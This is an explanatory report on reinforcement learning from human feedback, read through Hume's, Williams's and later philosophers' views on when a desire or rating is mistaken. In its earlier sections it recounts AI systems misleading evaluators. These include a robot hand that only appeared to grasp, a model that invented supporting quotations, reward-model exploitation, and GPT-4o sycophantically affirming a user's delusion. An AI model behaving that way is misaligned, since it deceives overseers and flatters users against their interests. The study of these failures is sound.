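# Human feedback given on false beliefs and partial observation: which failures a Humean view counts as error

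## How human feedback trains a model and how the evaluator can be mistaken

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of what it produces. Developers use it when they cannot write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and is still a standard stage in making a chat model.

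An evaluator is anyone whose judgement of an output developers use to train or select a model, whether a paid rater or an ordinary user. A model trained on human feedback picks up some of its evaluators' judgement, including their mistakes. It is not obvious what counts as a mistake, because a rating seems to express a preference, and on a view that goes back to David Hume, one can fault a desire only through a false belief connected with it.

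### From comparisons to a trained model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) turned an older idea into a practical method, using Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. For each pair, they marked one clip as better, called the two equally good, or said they could not compare them. The researchers discarded the pairs that contractors could not compare. Each answer typically took three to five seconds.

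Those answers train a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two clips a person would prefer and gives each clip a score. The policy, the rule the system uses to choose its actions, then learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model. As the policy changes, people compare clips of its new behaviour, and their answers improve the reward model. According to OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. These took an evaluator less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring formula by hand, which produced a clumsier backflip.

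Reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, which is more than people will watch, so a reward model scores most of it for them. In these experiments, humans judged less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model extrapolated from their judgments to the rest. A mistaken comparison between two clips therefore also shifts the scores of other behaviour that nobody looked at.

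Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same steps to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, with a team of 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts for the model to imitate. They then ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. In the last stage, the researchers trained the policy on 31,000 further prompts, using only the reward model to score its answers. Raters preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT version was over a hundred times smaller.

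RLHF is now used alongside other methods. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a second kind of reinforcement learning for problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and a large and growing use of AI models as judges in place of people. The leading companies do not disclose how they divide the judging between people and AI models. But they still guard their human preference data as a competitive asset, and people still supply the ground truth where models are not yet reliable.

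### The choice rule

To get from choices to scores, developers need some assumption about how a person's choice depends on what that person values. Call the total value of everything that happened in one run of the system, by the evaluator's own desires, its return, and write it $G$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of an evaluator preferring $x$ to $y$ depends only on the difference between the two returns:

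$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(G(x) - G(y)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If $x$ and $y$ have the same return, the evaluator picks each half the time. If the return of $x is 1 higher, the evaluator picks $x$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Adding the same amount to both returns doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

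Developers cannot see $G$, so they use the rule in reverse to infer it from choices. If an evaluator picks $x$ over $y$ in 73 cases out of 100, the rule implies that $x$ is worth one unit more to that evaluator. In practice no one collects a hundred verdicts on each pair. Instead, the reward model assigns scores, and training penalises it by $-\log \sigma(d)$ for each comparison, where $d$ is the score of the chosen output minus the score of the rejected one. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen output scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Over many thousands of comparisons, the set of scores with the lowest total penalty is the one that best predicts what people picked.

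All of this works only if $G(x)$ is the value of what actually happened in $x$, so the evaluator must see $x$ and understand it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point out that earlier theoretical work on RLHF assumed that evaluators observe everything. Real evaluators often don't. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a chatbot's answer drawn from a web page may never have looked at the page. Lang and colleagues therefore work with the return the evaluator expects given what they saw, which can differ a good deal from the actual return.

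An evaluator who can observe everything may still make mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which an evaluator may read in full and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. They add that people may lack full access to their own values, at least when asked to state them as a number. Asking for comparisons instead partly addresses this second problem. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons partly because people found them easier than absolute scores in some tasks.

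The choice rule allows only for random error. An evaluator who picks the better option 73% of the time picks the worse one 27% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, so even an overwhelming difference in value produces the right answer only 95% of the time. Random mistakes average out as comparisons accumulate. But if an evaluator is wrong in the same direction every time, the data are consistent, and a reward model fitted by this rule will treat the mistake as a preference.

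### A hand, a statistic and a prophet

The best-known example comes from the 2017 work. The researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp an object (a ball in Lang and Forré's retelling), and evaluators judged its attempts on video. The trained policy put the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video even though the hand held nothing. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

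The evaluators were clearly mistaken, because they wanted the ball grasped and wrongly believed that the hand was grasping it. The repair changed only what they could see and left their wishes alone, which suggests that the fault was in their belief.

It is harder to say what went wrong when a rater approves an answer they cannot check. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024), raters had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). One question was about redirecting funds towards open-access journals, which are free to read. The right answer was that this could improve the publications. The model answered that publishers would end up with more money, and supported this with invented quotations giving figures for what open access would add to the British and Australian economies.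 Even if the figures were genuine, they would hardly settle how much publishers earn. The rater was convinced and wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

The rater had the passage on the screen, so nothing was hidden in the way the ball was. But the rater didn't have time to check the quotations against the text, and relied instead on statistics, which usually go with a good answer.

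Researchers dispute how often ordinary RLHF produces answers like this one. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that training had cut the passages so short that some 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model never received the passages. Under these conditions, a policy has little to learn except how to sound right. This is a serious criticism of any claim about what RLHF generally does to models, though Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The example still shows that a rater short of time approved a false answer because of evidence that did not exist.

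In the last case the false belief comes from the evaluator. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was extremely sycophantic. It tended to affirm whatever users believed or wanted to hear. Lambert gives the example of a user who said they felt like both "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful" and went along with the claim, though a sensible friend would have been worried.

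A person who holds such a belief can read the whole reply, understand it, and sincerely like it. More time or a better view would not help. If that person's approval is then used in training, it rewards the model for agreeing with something false. Lambert notes that preference data can strengthen this habit when it gives too much weight to being supportive or confident and too little to being accurate. He also reports an open question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers. A rater who did not write the prompt has less of their own opinion at stake.

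The evaluators of the robot hand misjudged what had happened in front of them, the rater of the open-access answer accepted its support without checking it, and the user of GPT-4o started with a mistake that the model then confirmed. All three gave, or would naturally give, a favourable rating that looks wrong.

### Goodhart's law and the missing objective

The usual diagnosis is Goodhart's law, which in its popular form is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Applied to RLHF, the law predicts that hard training against ratings will keep raising them after the thing they were supposed to measure has stopped improving. This seems to require a true objective that the ratings miss.

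Some failures in training on human feedback count as errors simply by the standard of what people would say if asked. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of human comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer carried over to the other, because the policy had begun to exploit quirks of the particular network it was trained against. This was an error by that standard because both reward models were attempts to predict people's answers.

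The gap in the three cases is instead between what people say and what their statements were meant to track. Wen and colleagues distinguish the reward used in training, the ratings that people actually give, and an "oracle" reward that stands for what developers truly want. For the questions about passages, the oracle is the verdict of three to five human readers without a time limit. This is sensible for a reading test, where there is a fact about what the passage supports and patient readers will mostly find it. But it means that the true objective is, in practice, more human judgement made under better conditions, and someone still has to explain why those conditions are better and what the judgement is right about.

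Much of what RLHF trains can't be checked against a source text. Raters compare the tone of two replies, or two poems about a goldfish, which is Lambert's example of preference standing in for correctness. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure aligns the model with the stated preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not with any broader notion of "human values". If those stated preferences are the target, the ratings can't be mistaken about it. The evaluators liked what looked like a grasp, the rater liked the answer with the statistics, and a user who feels like a prophet may well like to hear it confirmed. If value depends on what people want, it is unclear what makes any of these ratings wrong.

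## The Humean view: feedback is mistaken only through a false belief

Even if value depends on what people want, a rating can still be wrong, because people want many things because of what they believe, and beliefs can be false. David Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that a desire can go against reason only when it depends on a false belief. He was attacking an old view that reason and passion conflict, and that a good person follows reason. By "passion" he meant every desire, aversion and emotion, including quiet ones such as kindness to children.

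### Hume's two senses of "unreasonable"

Hume thought reason has two uses, working out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and learning from experience what causes what. He argued that neither can move anyone who does not already care about something. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to know what sum will settle it. Knowing that one thing causes another does not move us if we care about neither. Hume concluded that reason cannot oppose a passion either, since only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason alone produces no impulse. This is his argument for calling reason "the slave of the passions".

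Hume also had an argument about truth, which bears more directly on ratings. An idea is a copy of something, so it can be false if it fails to match what it copies. A passion, according to Hume, copies nothing and so cannot be false. Being angry is a state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. A passion can conflict with reason only through a judgement that comes with it.

Hume allowed two ways for a passion to be mistaken through a false belief. It may rest on a belief that something exists when it doesn't, as when someone grieves over a death that never happened. Or a person may misjudge cause and effect, and act on the passion by means that won't achieve the end. Hume says that he may want a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, and that his longing stops as soon as someone convinces him otherwise. He may also want to do something only as a means to something else,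 and he will become indifferent to it once he learns that it doesn't work.

He then took back part of this concession. Even when a passion rests on a false judgement, he wrote, it is "not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment". Without a false judgement, there is nothing to criticise. In his most notorious examples, he held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on one's finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger slight uneasiness. Nor is it contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is the lesser good for oneself. In favourable circumstances, a trivial pleasure can produce a stronger desire than a great one, which Hume found no more surprising than a one-pound weight lifting a hundred pounds when it is well placed.

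Hume's view is hard to accept when applied to raters. It implies that a rater who enjoys reading a charming answer, and picks it for that reason over a dull one, makes no mistake even if they know the charming answer is wrong and the dull one is right.

### Belief, desire and a glass of petrol

The premise that passions refer to nothing is hard to believe, because people are angry at someone or about something, and a desire for a robot hand to grasp a ball is about a ball. Modern philosophers who call themselves Humeans have mostly dropped this premise and looked for another way to reach the same conclusion. They start from a model of action that Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* (2009), defines as the view that the reasons that move us consist of desires and beliefs. For example, an evaluator marks a clip as better because they want to pick out a grasp and believe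 that this clip shows one. Marking the clip would make no sense if they had only the desire or only the belief.

Michael Smith, a leading defender of this model, distinguished beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. On the account he gave in "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), a belief that the hand is holding the ball tends to disappear when the person sees that it isn't, whereas a desire for the hand to hold the ball tends to persist and disposes the person to bring that about. A mismatch with the world therefore makes a belief false but leaves a desire merely unsatisfied. The Humean view requires only this much, that a desire can be about something without being true or false.

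Opponents doubt that the division is so clean. Sandis lists several, including Thomas Nagel and John McDowell, who hold that a belief alone can sometimes motivate a person. If they are right, a rater might act on a false belief about what is good, a kind of mistake that has no place in Hume's scheme. Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, asks why a state of mind cannot both be guided by the world and guide action, as emotions seem to do. A Humean can answer that fear of a dog, for example, is a belief that the dog may bite combined with a wish not to be bitten. That is plausible for fear of a dog but less so when a rater finds a reply condescending, because noticing the condescension is hard to separate from disliking it.

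The best-known example of a desire misdirected by a false belief comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1981). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams thought it very odd to say that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. It is more natural to say that he thinks he has a reason and is wrong. There is some support for saying that he does have a reason, because if he drinks, his desire for gin and his belief about the bottle explain why, just as they would if the bottle held gin.

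Williams turned this into a rule. A desire gives a person no reason to do something if the desire exists only because of a false belief, or if the person wrongly thinks the act would help satisfy it. Someone who acts in either case may still be acting rationally relative to the false belief, so the petrol drinker's mistake is in his belief and not in his reasoning.

Both parts of the rule apply to the man. He wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he takes it for gin. His desire for gin does not depend on the mistake, but drinking from the bottle won't satisfy it. Errors can be sorted into factual ones, which are false beliefs about what an output is or what happened, and instrumental ones, which are false beliefs about what will bring about something the person wants. His case is slightly awkward to classify because he is wrong about the liquid and, as a result, wrong about how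 to get a gin and tonic. It is simplest to classify an error by the false belief that came first, which makes his factual. A man who knows he has gin, and drinks it to cure a cold, makes only an instrumental error.

### A working test for ratings

We can draw a test for ratings from Hume's fruit example and Williams's gin example, though neither philosopher wrote about ratings or stated the test himself. A rating is mistaken if it would change once the evaluator's false belief was replaced with the truth and their desires stayed the same.

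"Desires" here must mean desires that do not depend on the false belief. In the gin case, we hold fixed the man's desire for gin. If we instead held fixed his desire to drink what is in the bottle, he would still drink it after learning that it was petrol, and by this test he would have made no mistake. Similarly, in Hume's example, a person who learns he was wrong about a fruit stops longing for it but is still fond of good fruit.

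Paid raters raise a similar question, since a contractor may not care whether a simulated hand ever grasps a ball. The Humean view still applies if the contractor wants to pick the clip that better fits the task description, whether out of conscientiousness or to get paid. Williams counted loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation among the things that can give a person reasons, so the view doesn't require raters to be selfish or to have a personal stake in what they judge.

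**A false belief about the output.** The evaluators of the robot hand made a factual error, because they would have marked the clip down if they had known the hand was empty. The rater who approved the open-access answer also made a factual error, provided that the rater wanted a correct answer and would not have accepted this one without the invented quotations.

A person can read an answer correctly but hold **a false belief about its effects**. Suppose someone with a wilting houseplant prefers an answer that recommends watering it every day. The roots are already rotting, and more water will kill the plant. The person wants the plant to live, so learning the truth about watering would reverse their preference. This is an instrumental error. Giving a rating also has effects, and people can make the same kind of error about those. For example, a user may mark a good answer down, falsely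 believing that this will make the next one shorter.

**Justified uncertainty.** Suppose an evaluator compares a long proof with a short one and cannot fully check either. After careful reading, she reasonably estimates a 70% chance that the long proof is correct and a 40% chance that the short one is, so she prefers the long proof. In fact, the long proof has a hidden flaw and the short one is correct. Knowing this would have changed her rating, but it would not have corrected a false belief, because she believed only that the long proof was more likely to be correct. On the Humean view, her rating was unlucky but not mistaken, although a reward model that treats it as a verdict on which proof is correct will learn the wrong answer.

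*The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (Hubin 2001) distinguishes three ways of judging a choice by a person's own desires: by the beliefs the person had, by the beliefs it would have been reasonable to have, or by the actual state of the world. The evaluator chose well given her own beliefs and given reasonable ones, but badly given the actual proofs. Someone deciding whether to keep her on as a rater should look at her beliefs and her evidence, but should also want to know which proof was correct when deciding whether to train on her answer.

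Williams went a little way towards counting ignorance as error, since he allowed that a person can have a reason without knowing it, if the unknown fact is closely enough related to the matter at hand. Counting all ignorance as error would mean judging ratings by what the evaluator would want with full information, which is a different standard. The line between a false belief and an uncertain one is also blurry. An evaluator who is 99% sure that a flawed proof is correct would ordinarily count as believing it. Hume, as Millgram reads him, put judgements of probability just below beliefs on a single scale of vividness.

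**Known risks.** Suppose a user can tidy a folder with one of two scripts. The quick one saves ten minutes but has a 1 in 20 chance of deleting files that would take three hours to restore. The slow one is safe. The expected loss from the quick script is 180/20, or nine minutes, which is less than it saves. The user knows all this, picks the quick script and loses the files. They will regret it, but their choice was not an error because they had no false belief. The same would be true at much worse odds, as long as they knew them, because Hume did not think it contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good.

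If the true chance was 1 in 10, however, the expected loss was 18 minutes, and the slow script was the better choice for saving time. The user was then wrong about how to save time, so the choice was an instrumental error whether or not the files survived.

On the Humean view, a false belief makes a rating mistaken only if the rating depends on it. Suppose a rater compares two poems and believes that her favourite is a sonnet, though it has fifteen lines rather than fourteen. If she would have liked it just as much after counting the lines, her rating isn't mistaken. If she had asked for a sonnet and was rewarding the poem for being one, the same belief would make her rating mistaken. Hume made the general point in *A Dissertation on the Passions* (1757), where he wrote that facts that excite neither desire nor aversion cannot move anyone to act, "whether mistaken or rightly apprehended".

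When an evaluator has several false beliefs, it is better to apply the test by correcting all those that bear on the rating together. A rater may approve a wrong answer both because they believe its invented quotations and because they misremember the subject. If only one belief were corrected, the other would still support the rating, and one might wrongly conclude that neither did any harm. Errors can also cancel out. A rater who overestimates an answer's accuracy and underestimates its usefulness may give the same rating they would have given had they known the truth, in which case using the rating does a developer no harm.

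Williams described another case that fits the test badly. A person may want some change because they have not vividly imagined what it would be like, and lose the desire once they do. For example, someone may have every fact about boats right but give top marks to a plan for living alone on one because they have not imagined the winters. One could stretch "false belief" to cover this failure of imagination, but that would make the test much vaguer.

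The user who felt like a prophet may have liked ChatGPT's agreement because they took it for a sound assessment of their powers. If so, they would have stopped liking it on learning the truth, and their approval was a factual error. If they only enjoyed hearing it, and would have enjoyed it just as much knowing it was false, their approval was not an error at all, though it might worry a friend. The approval alone doesn't show which is true.

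### Whether a Humean can fault a bad choice of means

So far, this report has assumed that instrumental errors are errors in the same sense as factual ones. Several philosophers deny that a Humean is entitled to this assumption, and some of them deny that Hume himself believed it.

Philosophers now use "Humean" for the view that practical reasoning consists entirely of working out how to satisfy one's desires. Millgram argues that Hume did not accept even this much, because his arguments, if valid, show that reasoning never arrives at a practical conclusion, even about means. In Millgram's version of Hume's fruit example, I want a persimmon, remember that the corner shop has none, and still want to go to the shop to get one. On Millgram's reading of Hume, I am not being irrational and have made no mistake, although most people's desires fade in such a case and creatures whose desires fade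 probably do better. Millgram also quotes a later passage of the *Treatise*, where Hume says that false judgements make a passion unreasonable only in "a figurative and improper way of speaking".

Millgram traces Hume's view that reasoning cannot end in a desire to his theory of how thoughts come to be about things. Hume took ideas to be something like mental pictures, which represent things by resembling them. A label can't mark such a picture as a belief, because if you write "belief" across the top of a picture of a landscape, you get a picture of a different landscape, one with writing in the sky. Only the picture's vividness can distinguish believing something from imagining it. But making a belief more or less vivid does not turn it into a desire. So desires could not be among the pictures, and since reasoning works only on pictures, it could not end in a desire.

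Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, agrees that Hume denied that actions can be rational, but does not think this leaves a gap to fill. He thinks Hume's account of how people act is complete and fits well with recent experimental psychology and behavioural economics. Others think that Hume had more to say about good practical reasoning. *Hume and practical reason*, a reply to Millgram, Korsgaard and others, argues that the sceptical reading assumes a Kantian idea of what practical reason has to do. On its reading, Hume thought that people reason practically when they put their values into words and assess one another's characters.

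The text supports Millgram's reading better, since Hume's remark about the passion and the judgement is difficult to read in any other way. But this should not trouble modern Humeans much. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, grants that Hume seems to have had no theory of practical rationality, and presents the modern theories as developed from his views. And if Hume's scepticism rests on a picture theory of thought that philosophers have long since abandoned, modern Humeans can abandon the scepticism too. As Millgram warns, they will then need their own arguments, because Hume's depend on that theory.

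Christine Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997) raises a problem that would also affect the descendants. She argues that people can be required to pursue their ends effectively only if other norms determine which ends they should have. As Hubin reconstructs her argument, she reads Hume as identifying what people want most with what they actually do. If that is right, nobody can fail to pursue what they want most, and a principle that nobody can break cannot guide anyone. To allow for failure, the Humean has to separate people's ends from their conduct and then say that people ought to serve their ends. This "ought" does not come from any desire, so the Humean has let in the sort of requirement of reason that Hume was trying to keep out.

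Economists call the idea that people want whatever they choose the doctrine of revealed preference, and RLHF developers can easily slip into something like it. A developer who takes an evaluator's values to be whatever scores best predict the evaluator's choices has ruled out mistaken feedback by definition, apart from random slips. Hubin agrees with Korsgaard that revealed preference makes the instrumental principle empty, but he blames revealed preference for this. He argues that behaviour alone never shows which features of a situation a person was responding to. He imagines a man called Arnold, who pays a dollar to sit in a jacuzzi, another for the sauna, another for the pool and another to go back to the jacuzzi. Arnold isn't confused, since he likes a change, but his payments look just like those of someone with circular preferences, who keeps paying to swap one thing for another and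 ends up with what they started with.

In the robot hand case, too, the evaluators' choices fit equally well with a desire for a grasp and a desire for something that looks like a grasp. The evaluators were mistaken only if they wanted a grasp.

Hubin's answer to the rest of the argument begins with another invented character, Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She stays quiet because she believes that keeping the peace will bring this about, but only standing up to her mother would work. Her policy fails by the standard of what she wants, just as watering the houseplant did, and we can say so without telling her what to want. In another version of the story, Amelia knows that she can't have a healthy relationship with her mother but keeps putting time and effort into it anyway. Hubin still describes her as choosing insufficient means, in Hume's phrase,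 although this time she has no false belief about her chances.

To explain why Amelia ought to serve her ends, Hubin borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For Hart, a statute is valid because it meets the conditions that a society accepts for making law, but the basic rule that sets those conditions is neither valid nor invalid. He compared asking whether that rule is valid to asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is really a metre long. Similarly, Hubin says, an act is rationally advisable for someone if it stands in the right relation to that person's ultimate ends, and those ends are brute facts about the person. Saying that Amelia ought, in this sense, to take the means to her ends only repeats what "advisable" means, so the Humean has not brought in an extra norm.

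This seems a good answer to the charge that Humeans cannot describe instrumental failure, but it gives them only a weak kind of "ought", as Hubin insists. He would urge a person with Nazi values to act against the reasons those values supply. If Korsgaard wants a requirement that binds even someone who does not care about it, Hubin has not given her one. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, supports her to the extent that he finds no genuine requirement to take the means to an end one merely happens to desire. Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, doubts that anyone has a stronger norm to offer. Such a norm would have to be one that we could reasonably expect people to comply with and that they could also violate, and Finlay finds no interpretation that meets both conditions. If he is right, the Humeans' critics cannot offer a stronger "ought" either.

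### If only the belief can be wrong

Even if Hume was right, on the strictest reading, that only the belief is ever at fault, the working test stays almost the same. A developer applying it has to establish that a belief was false and that the rating would have been different without it. The first is a fact about the output or its effects and the second is a fact about the evaluator's psychology, so neither involves calling the rating irrational. A developer who knows both has good grounds to discard the rating or collect it again, and "mistaken rating" is then shorthand for a rating that a mistaken belief produced.

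The strict reading depends heavily on how people happen to react to the truth. In the passage about the fruit, Hume wrote as if passions give way at once when someone corrects the belief behind them. Millgram points to a later passage in which Hume admits that a person already on the way to a goal may well carry on. If an evaluator learns that the robot hand is empty but stubbornly keeps the high mark, the strict reading implies that the mark was never mistaken, because the false belief made no difference to it. Hubin's version more sensibly counts the mark as mistaken, because the evaluator wanted to pick out a real grasp and the mark does not serve that end, whatever the evaluator would do on hearing the truth. The two versions agree about evaluators who respond to corrections in the ordinary way.

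They also disagree about lapses. A tired rater may know which answer is right, want to record it, and click on the shorter one anyway. The rater has no false belief, so on the strict reading there is no error, whereas Hubin can say that the rater failed by their own standard. Random lapses average out, but if tired raters regularly drift towards short answers, the reward model will learn to score short answers higher, which none of the raters would endorse. This seems clearly to be a failure of feedback, yet no false belief caused it, so the formula that feedback is mistaken only through a false belief does not cover it.

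A strict Humean could reply that the formula is fine and that the tired rater wants different things at five o'clock than at nine. Sugden (2021), in *Hume's experimental psychology and the idea of erroneous preferences*, gives this view some support. Sugden suggests that Hume, who studied human psychology without a theory of rational choice in mind, may have recognised features of it that modern behavioural economists have missed. Anyone who calls the five o'clock ratings errors has to explain why the nine o'clock desires are the ones that count.

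## Other standards of error: approval, informed desire and objective value

A developer could refuse to choose between the nine o'clock rater and the five o'clock rater, and treat every click as showing what the rater preferred at the time. No rating could then be mistaken, because approval would be the only standard. Philosophers who think Hume's standard counts too few mistakes have proposed stricter ones. Some judge a person's desires by what that person would want with better information, and others by what is worth wanting whether or not anyone wants it.

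### Approval as the last word

Treating every click as a preference follows the economists' doctrine of revealed preference, which Hubin rejects, as the last section described. Beck (2024) also opposes it in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, and thinks it needs answering again because other philosophers have been reviving it.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended something close to it against colleagues who wanted to bring brain scans and other psychological evidence into economics. They argued that economists build their models to explain choices, so other kinds of evidence can neither confirm nor refute them. Economists can test two models that predict different choices by watching what people choose, and they don't need to know which model is right about the mind when both predict the same choices.

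An RLHF developer could say much the same, because a reward model can predict people's preferences equally well whether they come from admiration or habit. The view is also morally attractive. A developer who overrules ratings because people "really" want something else replaces their judgement with another person's, usually the developer's own. When a reader prefers one of two poems about a goldfish, it is hard to see what could overrule that choice.

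Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon revealed preference. He thought its defenders reasonably wanted testable theories but wrongly concluded that economists must not mention mental states they cannot observe. In a game, a player chooses only a move, and the outcome also depends on the other player. If a goalkeeper dives left and the ball goes right, we cannot infer that the goalkeeper wanted to concede.

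Hausman's best-known example, from *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), is Romeo. Juliet has taken a drug that makes her look dead. Romeo believes she is dead and kills himself, when he could have waited and lived with her. If choices reveal preferences directly, Romeo preferred death to a life with Juliet, when in fact he preferred the reverse. We can infer what he wanted from his choice only if we know what he believed.

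One reply is to describe the options as Romeo saw them. He chose death over life without Juliet, and that reveals a preference he had. But this description relies on his belief, and the theory was supposed to work without beliefs. Economists can try to infer the belief from his choices too, by offering him a bet on whether Juliet will wake up. He would have bet that she wouldn't. This is a fair defence of choices as evidence, but they are now evidence of both a belief and a desire. A choice can therefore be mistaken, because the belief behind it can be false.

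Another reply is to look at the wider pattern of a person's choices. Romeo defied his family and risked his life to be with Juliet, so drinking the poison conflicts sharply with everything else he did. This reply works for Romeo because he made his mistake only once, but the evaluators of the robot hand made theirs repeatedly, and their choices were consistent until OpenAI added the white lines. A strict believer in revealed preference has to say that the researchers replaced one set of preferences with another, and cannot say why the second set was better to train on.

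Some critics think that Hausman conceded too much. Berneman argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that choices would not reveal preferences even if we knew the person's beliefs. The economist Schipper, replying to Gul and Pesendorfer, argues that standard economics itself has content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal. Romeo's case is enough to settle the matter for ratings without either argument, because someone who adopts approval as the only standard has no reason to let evaluators see better.

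### What people would want if they knew more

People often want things that then disappoint them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy together. Sobel also imagines having no desire to try pineapple, even though he would love it if he did. Many philosophers, since at least Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, have concluded that what is good for people depends on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts. These include facts about what an experience would be like, so the standard requires imagination as well as information.

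A Humean can count the marriage as a mistake because the woman wants a happy marriage and this one won't give it to her. Hubin treats disappointment of this kind as a sign that the person never wanted the thing for its own sake. The pineapple case is harder because someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no false belief about it. The working test only replaces false beliefs with true ones, so it does not change their indifference. The same is true of a user who always picks short answers because they have never seen a good long one.

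Richard Brandt set out a demanding version of the idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. The process excludes praise, threats and loaded language, so that only the facts influence what the person desires. On this view, a desire that would fade under the process is irrational, and so is lacking a desire that it would produce.

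A desire can be irrational by Brandt's standard but not by Hume's. Suppose a rater came to dislike sentences that begin with "and" because she learned at school that only ignorant people write them. She no longer believes this and has no other reason for the dislike, but she still has it and marks answers down for such sentences. Because the dislike no longer depends on a false belief, her ratings are not errors by Hume's standard. By Brandt's, the dislike is irrational, and her ratings are faulty too, if she would lose it by repeatedly reminding herself where it came from and how often writers she admires begin sentences that way. If she would still dislike them, her ratings are not faulty by Brandt's standard either.

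But picturing facts vividly can also destroy desires that don't seem mistaken. Allan Gibbard observed that someone who vividly pictured the workings of their companions' intestines might no longer want to eat with them. Wanting to eat with them is still not a mistake. Brandt could say that such facts aren't relevant, but he would then need a test of relevance that doesn't simply pick the facts that leave good desires intact.

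Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, rather than what the informed version would want for itself. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves milk because it is familiar. He is in fact dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel, and milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with full knowledge of his body, history and surroundings, and unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear liquids, so on Railton's view clear liquids are what is good for Lonnie. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but wants and drinks clear liquids. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, which Railton explains by saying that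 Tad's wants fitted his interests better.

Railton used an adviser because the two selves need different things. Lonnie-Plus already has all the information, so he needs no more, but he would want Lonnie to get some. Lonnie-Plus also takes Lonnie's tastes into account, including how unpleasant Lonnie would find the clear liquids.

Lonnie makes an ordinary instrumental error if he thinks that milk will settle his stomach. But he also wants milk because he craves something familiar, and Railton can say that acting on this craving would be bad for Lonnie even if he had no belief about what milk would do.

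David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), required less information than Railton did and relied mainly on imagination. He held that valuing something is wanting to want it, and that a thing is a value if we would value it after imagining it as fully as possible. His standard handles well the last section's case of the person who knew every fact about boats but had not imagined the winters.

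In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith tied our reasons to what we would want ourselves to do if we were fully rational, which for him included having a coherent and well-justified set of desires. He thought fully rational people would all have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If so, two raters who disagree about how blunt an assistant should be with a grieving user can't both be right. Most Humeans expect desires to differ even among fully rational people, and informed desire would then give each rater a different standard.

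### Whether there is one informed point of view

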